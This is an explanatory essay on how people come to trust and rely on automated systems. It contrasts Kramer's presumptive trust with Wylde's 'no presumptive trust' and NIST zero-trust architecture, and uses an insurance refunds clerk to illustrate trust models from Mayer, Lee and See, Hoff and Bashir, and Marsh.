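# Presumptive trust and no presumptive trust: how people come to rely on automated systems, and how far they should

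## What it means to presume trust in a machine

Trust in automation is the study of how people come to depend on machines that calculate, advise or act for them. Most of the work comes from psychology, organisation studies and human factors, the field that studies how people operate equipment. Computer security has a separate literature on designing networks without assuming that any user will behave well. These fields differ on whether to begin with trust. Presumptive trust means trusting a system from the start until it fails, while no presumptive trust means withholding trust until someone has verified the system.

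A clerk in an insurance company's refunds office might use a program that reads a customer's file and calculates how much the company owes, say £412.60. She can pay that amount, or she can first work out the sum herself from the policy and payment dates in the file, and pay only if the two figures agree. Each check takes ten minutes, so checking all sixty files in the day's queue would take ten hours.

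### The terms, with the clerk as the example

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the trustor. When a clerk relies on a program for a figure, she is the trustor and the program is the trustee. She is vulnerable because a wrong figure could lead to a reprimand or an afternoon of corrections.

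Reliance means depending on a system's output. If a clerk pays the amount a program gives her without checking it, she has relied on the program, whatever she feels about it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who look for health information with chatbots, uses the researchers Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that trust is a broad impression of a system, while reliance varies from case to case. The clerk may therefore have one opinion of the program but decide sixty times a day whether to rely on it.

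The program's trustworthiness consists of the properties that justify relying on it, such as how often its figures are right for this type of policy. Perceived trustworthiness is what the clerk believes about those properties. Her propensity to trust is the general willingness to trust that she had before she saw the program. Calibration is how well her trust matches the program's trustworthiness, and it is poor if she thinks the program errs once in a thousand files when it errs once in twenty. She over-relies when she pays a wrong figure and under-relies when she rejects a right one. She could avoid most of both by checking everything, but *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that cross-checking outputs for reliability takes time and attention, which the people doing it have little of.

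Kramer and Cook, in *Trust and Distrust in Organizations*, follow the political theorist Russell Hardin in treating trust as a relation with three parts: a trustor, a trustee and the particular matter at hand. The clerk might trust the program with motor policies but not with life policies, without being inconsistent.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting a program. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) sets out their reasoning. Genuine trust exposes a person to betrayal, and a car that breaks down has not betrayed anybody, so people can only rely on machines. The objection has some force against calling machines loyal or caring, but less against the definition above, which describes the clerk's attitude and implies no feelings in the program. Dropping the word "trust" would also leave no name for what she thinks of the program when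 she isn't using it.

Paaßen and colleagues make a stronger argument in the same work, using the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which people take on by deciding, and danger, which reaches them from outside. The clerk takes a risk when she pays without checking, but her decision also exposes the customer to danger, and nobody asked the customer to trust anything. A definition of trust based on the trustor's own vulnerability can therefore miss much of the harm.

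### Where trust and reliance come apart

People's reliance on a system does not always match their trust in it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students and had them compare explanations of electrical engineering problems. The explanations came from people or an AI system, and some contained errors. The interviewers hid the source labels at first and later showed them, sometimes swapped. The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They used the AI despite doubting it. One thought it was terrible at mathematics but still turned to it when stuck at two in the morning, because nobody else was awake. Another, who could consult it privately, admitted using it "way more than I probably should".

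Pal and colleagues conclude that the students' trust depended on their judgement of competence, while their reliance depended on access, anonymity and freedom from embarrassment. This is a believable explanation of why trust and reliance differed, but the study included only eight students from one discipline, so it can't show how common the pattern is. It also measured reliance largely through the students' stated preferences.

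In a much larger survey with similar results, Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey, working with KPMG, questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), 66% used AI with some regularity and 46% were willing to trust it. At least a fifth of the respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. Using AI doesn't always mean relying on it, because someone who checks every line is still a user. But KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that, at work, 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% make mistakes because of AI.

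The task also matters. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. A clerk with a complicated file late on a Friday may make the payment the program recommends without trusting the program any more than usual.

So her supervisor can't infer her trust from what she does. Suppose she accepts 58 of the day's 60 figures. She might do so because the program is excellent, but a tired clerk might accept as many from a poor one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that such agreement may only mean that the person and the system had reached the same answer, right or wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, repeats a warning from earlier reviews against taking observed dependence as a sign of trustworthiness.

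### Kramer's presumptive trust

The idea of presumptive trust comes from research on organisations, particularly that of Roderick Kramer, a social psychologist at Stanford. In *Creating more trusting and trustworthy organizations*, Kramer, Harris and colleagues (2014) observed that the American public thought so poorly of business that low trust had become virtually the default. They asked what distinguishes high-trust organisations from others, and concluded that members of high-trust organisations take trust for granted. In their view, trust is most effective and durable once it has become almost tacit.

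Nobody in a large company can look into the character of every colleague, so people rely on expectations about the organisation. Kramer and colleagues name four kinds: expectations about identity, roles, rules and leaders. Suppose that before the program arrived, an assessor worked out the refunds, and the clerk paid his figures without recalculating them, though she might never have met him. He was a member of the same company, which is the identity expectation. He held the post of assessor, and she assumed that the company trained people for that post. Office rules required him to record his working. The head of the department did careful work and had made it clear that she expected the same of others.

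According to Kramer and Cook, this kind of trust helps an organisation by lowering transaction costs (members spend less time on bargaining and monitoring), making members more willing to cooperate, and encouraging them to defer to authority when appropriate.

Kramer wrote about people, so the account needs some adjustment to fit the program. Three of the four bases apply fairly easily. The program now does the assessor's job, the company presumably has rules for buying and testing software, and a manager told the staff to use it. The fourth, shared identity, is hard to apply to a program, and so is one of the benefits of presumptive trust. In Kramer and Cook's volume, the political scientist Gary Miller argues that supervisors who relax their surveillance can get extra voluntary effort in exchange. The bargain holds because each side can punish the other, the supervisor by tightening the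 monitoring and the worker by doing the bare minimum. Checking a program less does not make it work harder. The clerk does save ten minutes a file when she stops checking, so the case for presuming trust has to rest on that time and on whether the program deserves trust.

People seem to extend something like presumptive trust to software. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trial of CoSLR, a system that helps researchers carry out systematic literature reviews. After a short session, 63 participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. Twenty-two gave a 4 or a 5, nineteen gave a 1 or a 2, and the rest gave a 3. No participant had completed a full review, so those who gave a 4 or a 5 had little evidence to go on. Participants who expected the system to save them more time also tended to trust it more, though the link was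 modest (a rank correlation of 0.30). *Usable Is Not Enough* interprets this as a sign that a general attitude to AI partly influenced their answers.

If so, some of the 22 would be cases of high propensity rather than presumptive trust. Propensity is a person's general tendency to trust systems, while presumptive trust is placed in a particular system because of where it is used and who backs it. Even a wary clerk can presume trust in a program that head office installed. The ratings can't distinguish the two, and they record what people said about their trust rather than what they did.

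Kramer and colleagues qualify their recommendation by warning that too much presumptive trust can create vulnerabilities and risks where misplaced trust does serious harm, and that presumptive trust without actual trustworthiness would be hollow and invite abuse. The clerk is exposed to this risk because none of the four expectations involves checking a figure. If the program mishandles one class of policy, the post, the rules and the manager's endorsement all stay as they were, and she goes on paying wrong amounts with a clear conscience.

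### Three meanings of "no presumptive trust"

Allison Wylde, a management researcher at Cardiff University, used the phrase "no presumptive trust" in *Zero trust* (2021) for the starting point of zero trust, the security doctrine under which a network verifies every request, including those from inside. She compared zero trust with the model of Mayer and colleagues and did not discuss Kramer by name. In *Questions of trust in norms for cyber security* (2022), she made the opposition explicit by describing zero trust as a reversal of norms founded on presumptive trust. In a paper on AI assistants for security teams, Wylde writes that implicit trust is the norm in AI, while cyber security now mandates zero trust.

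The phrase "no presumptive trust" is less clear than it looks. In a 2021 comparison, Wylde puts it where the older model has propensity to trust, but also says that zero trust assumes threats or malicious actors from the start and relies on constant control and monitoring. A person can hold any one of these ideas without the others. In *Who Put the Zero in Zero Trust?*, Ross (2024) discusses a similar confusion over zero trust and "digital trust", a term used by the professional association ISACA, and thinks much of the apparent contradiction between them is a matter of definition.

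**A neutral belief.** On her first morning with the program, the clerk has no evidence about it and no view yet on whether the £412.60 is right. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends this position, arguing that a user may reasonably withhold deference from a system that has not demonstrated its reliability, and that doing so is not a knee-jerk rejection of technology. It also counts a poor track record as a reason to withhold deference, but that is evidence against the system, so the clerk would no longer be neutral. Psychologists have not always allowed for such a neutral state. Paaßen and colleagues describe one family of models with a neutral zone between trust and distrust, although people in that zone are already suspicious and looking for clues to the other party's intentions. They also discuss the psychologist Mayo's proposal that people pause and consider the content before they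 accept or reject it, which is closer to the clerk's state.

A neutral clerk works out the first files by hand and uses the results to decide whether to trust the machine. After its answers have matched hers a hundred times, she checks only a few files. Mayo adds the condition that pausing before trusting helps people who already know something about the subject, so a clerk who can't do the sum herself will have to find someone who can.

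Distrust involves an expectation of hostility. Paaßen and colleagues quote Lewicki and co-authors, who define distrust as "confident negative expectations regarding another's conduct". Such confidence needs grounds, just as trust does. A refund program has no intentions towards anyone, so any hostility must come from people, such as a thief who has got into the records or an organisation whose interests conflict with those of the person affected. Paaßen and colleagues give the example of a health insurer that uses a certified risk score to raise someone's premium. That person has good reason for distrust even if the score passes every technical test.

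A clerk who suspects a thief has to do more than recheck the arithmetic, because a thief can leave the amount alone and change the bank account. She phones the customer on a number from an old letter, asks who last edited the record, and may refuse to pay. A hundred correct figures reassure her very little, since a patient thief would not have touched them. She will also reject some legitimate payments. Mayo calls the distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword" because it makes people more alert to false information but also more likely to disbelieve true information.

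A manager might require clerks to recalculate every refund above £400, however much they trust the program. A clerk who thinks the program is superb must still check a refund of £412.60, even if her figures have matched the program's a hundred times, until the manager changes the rule. The rule's main appeal is that it doesn't depend on her mood, but it works only if she does the sum. A clerk who is already sure of the answer will be tempted to click through, and *Usable Is Not Enough* warns that a checkpoint people click through produces the appearance of oversight without the substance.

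"No presumptive trust" means starting without trust in a machine and waiting for verification before relying on it. A person can take this position while remaining neutral about the machine's reliability, without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. A manager who wants a clerk to recalculate a program's first hundred figures should ask for exactly that, because the clerk could take "don't trust it" as an instruction to look for fraud.

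## Models that start from a person's willingness to trust

The clerk is already inclined to trust or doubt such programs, however the manager words the instruction. Most models of trust in automation begin with that inclination. They are based on a model that Mayer and colleagues published in 1995, which describes one person trusting another at work. Researchers who adapted it had to decide which parts still applied when the trustee was a machine.

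### From propensity to taking a risk

The model is easier to follow with a human trustee. Suppose the clerk joined the office when the assessor still worked out the refunds. On her first day she knew nothing about him, so her trust in him depended on her propensity to trust. Mayer and colleagues treat propensity as a trait that is stable across situations, and they expect it to vary with personality, culture and upbringing. Their first proposition is that the higher a trustor's propensity, the more she will trust a trustee before she has any information about him. Two new clerks can therefore trust the same assessor to different degrees.

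Within a few weeks she has formed a view of him, which Mayer and colleagues divide into perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability covers the skills that matter in a particular domain, so she might think him excellent at arithmetic but very bad with angry customers. Benevolence is how far she believes he wants to do her good for reasons other than his own profit, as a mentor might help a protégé without having to. Integrity is her belief that he keeps to principles she finds acceptable. An assessor who reduced every refund to please the shareholders would be keeping to a principle, but she would think he had integrity only if she approved of that principle.

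The second proposition is that her trust depends on these three perceptions and her propensity, but it doesn't assign them weights. Mayer and colleagues think that a lack of any one of the three can undermine trust, but also that a fair amount of trust may develop without high ratings on all of them. They discuss an able manager who shows little integrity towards most people but repeatedly favours one employee. She might feel safe with him, or she might wonder when he will treat her like the others, and they think her propensity partly determines which. So she relies on her propensity when she has no evidence, and it also affects how she interprets mixed evidence.

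They expect integrity to matter most at the start, because the clerk can learn about it from colleagues who have worked with the assessor. His benevolence towards her takes longer to judge, because she can only learn about it by dealing with him herself.

So far she has only been willing to rely on him, which carries no risk. She takes a risk when she pays his figure without recalculating it, which Mayer and colleagues call "risk taking in relationship". She does this if her trust is greater than the risk she perceives in the situation, but if the risk is greater, she gets out the policy and works out the figure herself. Perceived risk here means the chances of gain and loss that come from something other than the assessor, such as the size of the payment. She might trust him exactly as much over a refund of £41,260 as over one of £412.60 and still check the larger one.

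The payment then turns out to be right or wrong, and the result changes what she thinks of his ability, benevolence or integrity, which in turn changes her trust. In an earlier account, by Boyle and Bonacich, outcomes changed trust directly. Including her judgment of him explains why the same wrong figure can reduce her trust by different amounts. If she puts it down to a slip over a rare kind of policy, she will doubt his ability with that policy. If she thinks he guessed and hid it, she will doubt his integrity, and probably everything else he sends her.

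Some evidence supports treating propensity and perceived trustworthiness as separate. A 2007 meta-analysis by Colquitt and co-authors, cited in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024), found that the two are correlated but that each has its own effect on trust between people. The comparison of trust with risk is harder to test. Mayer and colleagues propose measuring trust with surveys and risk-taking by observing behaviour, but they give no common scale for judging whether trust exceeds risk. This makes the clerk's decision easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

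### Performance, process and purpose

Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to cases where the trustor perceives the trustee to act and react with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain takes a risk but has nobody to trust, since even the forecasters don't control the weather. A refund program falls somewhere between the assessor and the rain, because it is an identifiable thing that does a job for the clerk but has no volition.

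Nine years later, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* dropped volition from the definition. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Treating trust as an attitude rather than a willingness puts it a step earlier in the scheme the paper takes from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. The clerk believes the program seldom errs, so she thinks well of it, so she intends to pay without checking, and then she pays. Each step can fail to lead to the next. She may trust the program but have even more confidence in her own arithmetic, or she may intend to use it and find that setting it up takes longer than doing the sum herself.

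Lee and See replaced the three perceptions with performance, process and purpose. Performance replaces ability and covers what the automation does, now and in the past. Process replaces integrity and covers how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose replaces benevolence and covers why the designers built the automation and whether people are using it as intended. The clerk might have seen the program get two hundred motor refunds right, which is good performance. She might then learn that it ignores the date a customer cancelled, a fault of process that did not show up in any of those two hundred files. Or she might find that the designers built it for motor policies and the office has started using it for life policies, which is a problem of purpose.

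Predictability also matters more when the trustee is a machine. Mayer and colleagues argue that it is not enough for trust, since a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody confides in him. Lee and See treat predictability as part of performance. In studies they review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged operators' trust more than a large constant error, and trust could develop despite a systematic fault once operators could compensate for it. If a program underpays every refund by exactly £10, a clerk who knows to add £10 will find it nearly as useful as a correct one, though she would think differently of a human assessor who made the same error.

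People can also acquire the evidence in a different order. Research on couples suggested that trust starts from predictable behaviour and ends in faith. Muir and Moray found the reverse in a 1996 study of automation, where operators who had read a description of its purpose began with high faith in it. Lee and See explain that a new machine often comes with a clear statement of its purpose but no record of how well it performs. This early trust rests on information about the particular machine, even if that information is only the maker's claim, so it doesn't come from propensity.

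Lee and See kept the feedback from outcomes and gave it a larger role. People learn about automation mostly by relying on it, so an operator who distrusts a system may never see the evidence that would change her mind. They suggest that a small difference in predisposition could lead one operator to switch the automation on and another to keep manual control. The first would then see it work and trust it more, while the second's trust would decline. This is a conjecture to explain why people differ so much in experiments. There is better evidence for how faults affect trust over time. In work by Lee and Moray, a fault had its largest effect on trust immediately, and the effect then faded. An equation of this form accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance.

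### Whether a machine can be benevolent

The move from benevolence to purpose changed the concept as well as the name. According to McGrath and colleagues, benevolence arguably requires intention, which they think machines still lack, so the user's judgement of the system's purpose stands in for a judgement of its designer. Lee and See similarly write that automation has no intentions but embodies those of its designers.

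Their idea of purpose, however, has two parts that can conflict. The first is that people use the system as its designers intended. The second, taken from the concept of benevolence, is that the trustee is well disposed towards the trustor. Suppose an insurer commissions a program to find every lawful reason for reducing a refund. The insurer's staff use it as intended, but that should not reassure the customer. Designers' intentions benefit users only as far as the designers' interests allow, so anyone stating a system's purpose should also state whom it serves.

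A user can also see benevolence where there is none. Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition requires only that the trustor perceive the other party to have volition, and Lee and See note that people may attribute intentions to automation as it takes on human traits such as speech. Someone who believes a chatty assistant wishes her well therefore technically meets the definition. Her belief may raise her trust, but if the assistant has no intentions, she can't judge from its apparent goodwill whether its answers are right.

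People treat human and machine trustees somewhat differently. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some thought they were handing it to another operator, but an automatic controller always ran the pump. These participants delegated more readily if they thought others considered them untrustworthy. For participants who knew they were delegating to a machine, reputation made no difference, and the decision was more closely tied to how much they trusted it. Lee and See connect this difference with a lack of symmetry, since a machine forms no opinion of its user.

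In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) apply the 1995 model to tools that write code. They mention Thomas Metzinger as one of the philosophers who object to speaking of trust in machines. Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, criticized the group's guidelines as ethics washing that served companies. Other philosophers have adapted theories of trust to fit AI. For benevolence, Baltes and colleagues draw on work on AI governance, which holds that people can perceive a system as benevolent only if regulation, audits and standards cover the whole process of building it. In one of the works they cite, Manzini and co-authors call for evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices and oversight by outside bodies.

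This advice is practical because the clerk can find out who audits the program but can't assess its benevolence. However, audits and standards are evidence of something closer to integrity than to benevolence, since they show that a company follows acceptable rules, which it may do only because an auditor is watching. Mayer and colleagues warn that strong controls can hold back trust between people, because good conduct then looks like obedience to the controls. An audit can't show the clerk whether the developer has goodwill toward her, but it can give her good grounds for relying on the program, which is what she needs for a refund figure.

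### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

In the earlier models, characteristics of the person, the surroundings and the system all contribute to a single attitude. In 2015 Hoff and Bashir kept this division but, according to McGrath and colleagues, treated the three as sources of different layers of trust, which together influence reliance.

Dispositional trust is the old propensity narrowed to automation, a person's tendency to trust machines whatever the machine or the setting. Hoff and Bashir relate it to age, gender, culture and personality. The narrowing seems sensible, since the clerk might trust strangers easily and computers hardly at all. Situational trust varies with the difficulty of the task, the workload, the level of risk, and the person's passing states, such as mood and attention. Learned trust comes from experience of how well the system performs. The program's look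 and the way it addresses the clerk affect her learned trust only through how well she thinks it works.

Suppose the clerk likes computers, is behind with her files on a Friday and has seen the program make two mistakes that week. Her disposition makes her more likely to pay, and perhaps the backlog does too, but her experience of the program makes her less likely to. The layers are useful to her manager because each calls for a different response. He can reduce the backlog or show her the program's error record, but he can do little about her temperament.

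The drawback of Hoff and Bashir's layered account is that it lets the level of risk change situational trust itself. For Mayer and colleagues, the size of a refund affects how the clerk acts on her trust, but not the trust itself. Lee and See likewise treat perceived risk as separate from trust, and combine the two when the operator forms an intention. If the clerk checks a refund of £41,260, she may trust the program as much as ever under the earlier models, whereas under the layered account she may trust it less for this payment. Her behaviour would be the same either way, so the choice of model matters mainly for interpreting her answer when someone asks how far she trusts the program.

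How much trust depends on the person rather than the machine may vary with the kind of machine. McGrath and colleagues compare two meta-analyses. In 2011, Hancock and co-authors found that the robot's characteristics drove trust in robots and that human characteristics had little influence. In 2021, Kaplan and co-authors found that human characteristics did predict trust in AI, with competence, expertise, culture and gender among the stronger predictors. These categories are broad, and neither result isolates propensity to trust.

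### Putting numbers on trust and risk

A year before the 1995 model appeared, Marsh (1994) tried to put trust and risk on one scale in his doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*. The thesis gives software agents a way to decide whether to cooperate with one another. Marsh also hoped that its formulas would make discussion of human trust more precise, so the clerk can stand in for one of his agents.

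Trust in Marsh's scheme ranges from −1 up to, but not including, +1. A value of −1 is complete distrust, which an agent normally reaches by considering the other's record. Zero can mean that the agent has no information about the other, is indifferent to it, or has had mixed experiences with it. Marsh excludes +1 because it would be blind trust, and he doesn't regard an agent that has stopped considering the other party as trusting it.

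Each agent has a basic trust, which is its general disposition and corresponds to propensity. It has a general trust in each agent it knows, and a situational trust in that agent for a particular job. Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. He calculates the last of these as follows:

*situational trust = estimated trust × utility × importance*

Utility is what the agent stands to gain, from −1 to +1, and importance is how much the job matters to it at the time, from 0 to 1. The agent estimates trust from the values it remembers from similar occasions, and how it does this depends on its disposition. An optimist takes the highest value, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the mean.

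Suppose the clerk has used the program for three batches of files, and her trust in it was 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. She rates the utility of relying on it today at 0.9 and the importance of the job at 0.8, which multiply to 0.72. Her situational trust is 0.72 times her estimate of her trust in the program. If she is an optimist, she uses the highest past value, 0.8, and gets 0.576. If she is a realist, she uses the mean, 0.5, and gets 0.36. If she is a pessimist, she uses the lowest, 0.2, and gets 0.144.

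Whether she relies on the program depends on a second quantity, the cooperation threshold, which situational trust has to exceed:

*threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + estimated trust) × importance*

Marsh works through a case of two agents who each have a piece of furniture too heavy to move alone, with a perceived risk of 0.4 and a perceived competence of 0.7. With those values the clerk's decision comes out like this:

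| Disposition | Estimated trust | Situational trust | Threshold | Relies on the program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.8 | 0.576 | 0.213 | Yes |
| Realist | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.267 | Yes |
| Pessimist | 0.2 | 0.144 | 0.356 | No |

The program and the memories are the same in every row. Disposition affects the decision twice, because a low estimate reduces the clerk's situational trust and also raises the threshold that trust has to pass. The optimist would go ahead even if the perceived risk rose from 0.4 to 1, while the pessimist would go ahead only if the risk fell to about 0.16.

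The realist's decision in the table to rely on the program depends on which version of Marsh's threshold formula is used. His original formula left out estimated trust, and he considered returning to it because the newer one works badly when trust is negative. The original formula gives everybody a threshold of 0.457, so the optimist still relies on the program but the realist refuses.

Marsh added importance to capture something that utility misses, such as an order from a superior. But in this pair of formulas, importance multiplies both the situational trust and the threshold, so it cancels out. If the clerk lowered the importance of the job from 0.8 to 0.1, no decision in the table would change. Marsh offers another threshold for urgent jobs, which divides by importance, but he concedes that this threshold is higher even though the aim was to get the job done.

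Another difficulty is that a distrust of −0.5 multiplied by a utility of −0.5 gives a positive number, and Marsh calls the resulting behaviour Machiavellian. Limited memory also causes problems: if 0.8 was the clerk's oldest value and she forgets it, her situational trust as an optimist drops from 0.576 to 0.36 although the program has done nothing wrong. Marsh presented the formalism as something for others to criticise and correct. Its numbers don't show how much the clerk should trust the program, but anyone who uses them has to state what the 1995 model leaves open, including how much trust an agent with no experience starts with.

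### Whether these models presume trust

Mayer and colleagues' model allows a person to start out trusting but doesn't require it. Wylde's comparison could suggest otherwise, because it replaces propensity with no presumptive trust, as if propensity were itself a presumption of trust. Mayer and colleagues say that some people show blind trust, repeatedly trusting where most others would think it unwarranted, while others are unwilling to trust in most situations even when circumstances would support it. In their first proposition, they compare people along that range and set no minimum. A clerk who begins by checking every file therefore fits the model as well as a colleague who begins by checking none.

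It also describes what people do. A security manager could accept both propositions and still forbid staff to act on their propensity to trust, just as a road engineer can accept that some drivers like to drive fast and still set a speed limit.

Propensity to trust also has a less lasting influence than presumptive trust. Once the clerk has seen some results, her perceptions of the trustee also affect her trust. Lee and See report that predisposition matters most while a situation is ambiguous and less as the relationship goes on. Marsh describes an optimist whose trust can rise but never fall. This is the closest of these ideas to a standing presumption, but it goes further than presumptive trust, which a person is supposed to give up when the system fails.

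On a strict reading, the 1995 definition of trust excludes some presumptive trust. Mayer and colleagues adopt Luhmann's distinction between trust, where a person recognises a risk and accepts it, and confidence, where she never considers the alternative. Luhmann's example of confidence is leaving the house each morning without a weapon. A clerk who has never considered that the £412.60 might be wrong has the almost tacit trust that Kramer and his co-authors praised, but by Luhmann's distinction she is confident rather than trusting. The models in this tradition address her case least, though it may be a manager's greatest worry.

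People who are disposed to trust automation are not necessarily careless with it. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that high-trust people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do. That explanation still needs testing, but the figures count against treating a high propensity to trust as a fault to correct.

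In these models, a trusting start does have one advantage, which is that it helps a person gather evidence. Mayer and colleagues observe that people often have to act before they know enough. An employee who wants to learn whether a manager is benevolent may first have to make herself vulnerable, with something like blind faith, and see how he responds. Marsh's model has the same difficulty. An agent judges a stranger's competence by multiplying its own basic trust by the importance of the job. If its basic trust is zero, its situational trust is also zero, and the threshold for any risky job becomes infinite. The agent then refuses every stranger and never learns which of them it could have worked with. With the clerk's values for utility, importance and risk, basic trust has to be about 0.5 before the agent will work with a stranger.

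Marsh allows agents that have to cooperate without enough trust to get round this by continually assessing the other party. With a program, the clerk may not need to take the chance. Lee and See point out that people can observe automation that supplies information without relying on it, but not automation that carries out actions, unless they let it act. As long as the program only displays a figure, she can compare it with her own for a month and pay the amount she calculated. If the office lets the program send the money directly, somebody has to trust it with real payments before seeing how it handles them, unless the office first tests it on old files with known correct refunds.

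## Models that start without trust

If the office lets the refund program send money directly, somebody has to give the program access to the payment system. Security engineers developed zero trust for decisions of this kind. It sets rules for what a person, device or program may do on a network, and those rules apply even inside the building. Wylde has since applied it to trust more generally, including trust in AI assistants and in information. Zero trust provides clear guidance on whether the program should be able to pay a customer, but much less on whether £412.60 is the right amount.

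### Kindervag's case against trusted networks

Companies used to protect a network with a strong boundary and let people inside it move about fairly freely. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) compared such a network to a sweet with a hard shell and a soft centre, because an attacker who got through the shell could reach everything. Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, proposed zero trust as a replacement.

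His main example is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. The job gave him access to clients' passwords, and a criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report. He set up a laptop that let his partners download reports automatically, and they carried on for two years after he left the job in 2000. The bureaus never noticed, and they billed Ford's credit company, one of their customers, for the reports, so they had evidently taken the requests for Ford's own. Ford's credit company discovered the fraud in 2002 from its bills and from victims' complaints. The US government estimated that the group had stolen about 30,000 identities and caused at least $2.7 million in direct losses.

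Kindervag concluded that nobody can sort a network into trusted and untrusted parts. Firewalls at the time had one port labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted", and he would have treated both as untrusted. He also disliked the slogan "trust but verify", which Ronald Reagan used at the signing of a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. He thought the treaty worked because each side watched the other closely, whereas security staff had trusted by default and verified very little because verifying is hard work.

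He proposed three rules. An organisation should secure access to every resource wherever the request comes from, give each user the least access the job requires, and inspect traffic as well as log it, since a log alone does not stop an attack in progress. The second rule also guards against people with no criminal intent. In 2008 officials caught several US State Department employees looking at the passport records of presidential candidates, and one of them attributed it to "idle curiosity". Tighter access control would have prevented them from seeing the records.

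These cases and Kindervag's list of 26 insider breaches from the first half of 2010 show that insiders can do serious harm, but not how often they do or how much of that harm his rules would prevent.

### From the argument to a design

*Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2020, sets out a design in which a request isn't trusted just because of where on the network it came from. It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate decisions about each access request, with the least privilege needed, on a network that the organisation treats as compromised. NIST traces the approach to US defence work that predates the name, and to the Jericho Forum, which publicised the case against location-based trust in 2004.

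Airport passengers who have passed the security checkpoint can walk around the whole departure area, and everybody there counts as trusted. NIST calls such an area an implicit trust zone. Zero trust makes this zone as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to whatever needs protecting, as if each boarding gate had its own checkpoint.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached similar conclusions. Wylde lists ten principles from its drafts of 2019 and 2020. An organisation should first know its architecture, users, devices and services, and give each user and device a strong identity. It should then authenticate everywhere, know the health of its devices and services, and monitor them. It should base its policies on the value of what they protect, and control access accordingly. The last two principles are to trust no network, including the local one, and to choose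 services designed for zero trust.

### One request, from login to log-off

Suppose the clerk uses her office laptop to request a customer's file. NIST describes a similar case, in which someone with a company laptop wants to access a personnel database.

A small program on the laptop, the device agent, sends the request to a policy administrator, which passes it to a policy engine. The engine must establish whether the request comes from the clerk (authentication) and whether she may see this file (authorisation). It uses records of who she is and what her job requires, the known state of the laptop, the minimum conditions for opening the file, and reports of current attacks. A laptop without the latest security update might get restricted access or none.

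The engine uses what NIST calls a trust algorithm to combine this information. One type refuses a request unless it meets every condition on a list. Another type calculates a weighted score and compares it with a threshold for the resource. NIST leaves the weights to the organisation, so the following numbers are only an illustration. The insurer gives identity a weight of 0.5, the state of the device 0.3 and normal behaviour 0.2. It requires a score of at least 0.70 to read a file and 0.85 to change the customer's bank account.

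| | Identity | Device | Behaviour | Score | Read the file? | Change the account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m., at her desk | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.89 | Yes | Yes |
| 11 p.m., same laptop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.77 | Yes | No |

At eleven at night the clerk can still read the file but can't alter it. This is an example of least privilege. It resembles Marsh's comparison of trust with a threshold, except that neither the clerk's disposition nor her manager's affects the decision. But somebody chose the weights and thresholds, and a nervous administrator will choose higher thresholds than a relaxed one, so the settings may still reflect the administrator's propensity to trust.

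If the engine approves the request, the administrator sets up an encrypted channel between the laptop and a gateway in front of the database. Approval covers only this database and this session, so the user needs a separate decision for the payment system. The administrator closes the channel when the user finishes, the session times out, or something raises an alarm.

Monitoring continues in the meantime. In NIST's example, a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, and the system might send an alert if the number suddenly passes 100. An algorithm that treats each request separately could miss this, because each one might be within the officer's role. NIST therefore prefers algorithms that take recent history into account, though it warns that repeatedly asking people to log in while they behave normally makes a system hard to use. It also expects an initial tuning period,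 when badly configured rules refuse people who should get in.

The refund program goes through the same process, because NIST's term "subject" covers applications as well as people. It might have permission to read policies and payment dates but not to send money. The architecture can enforce that restriction thousands of times a day, which the clerk couldn't do without getting tired.

### Wylde's translation into trust theory

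Wylde's 2021 comparison covers the other parts of Mayer and colleagues' model as well as propensity. Wylde's 2023 paper, *Intelligent Virtual Assistants (IVAs)*, extends the comparison to AI assistants. It divides trust into what the trustor brings to the encounter (the antecedents), the assessment of the trustee, and the trustor's actions. The antecedents include prior experience of trusting, an idea from the conflict researcher Morton Deutsch. The following comparison draws on both papers.

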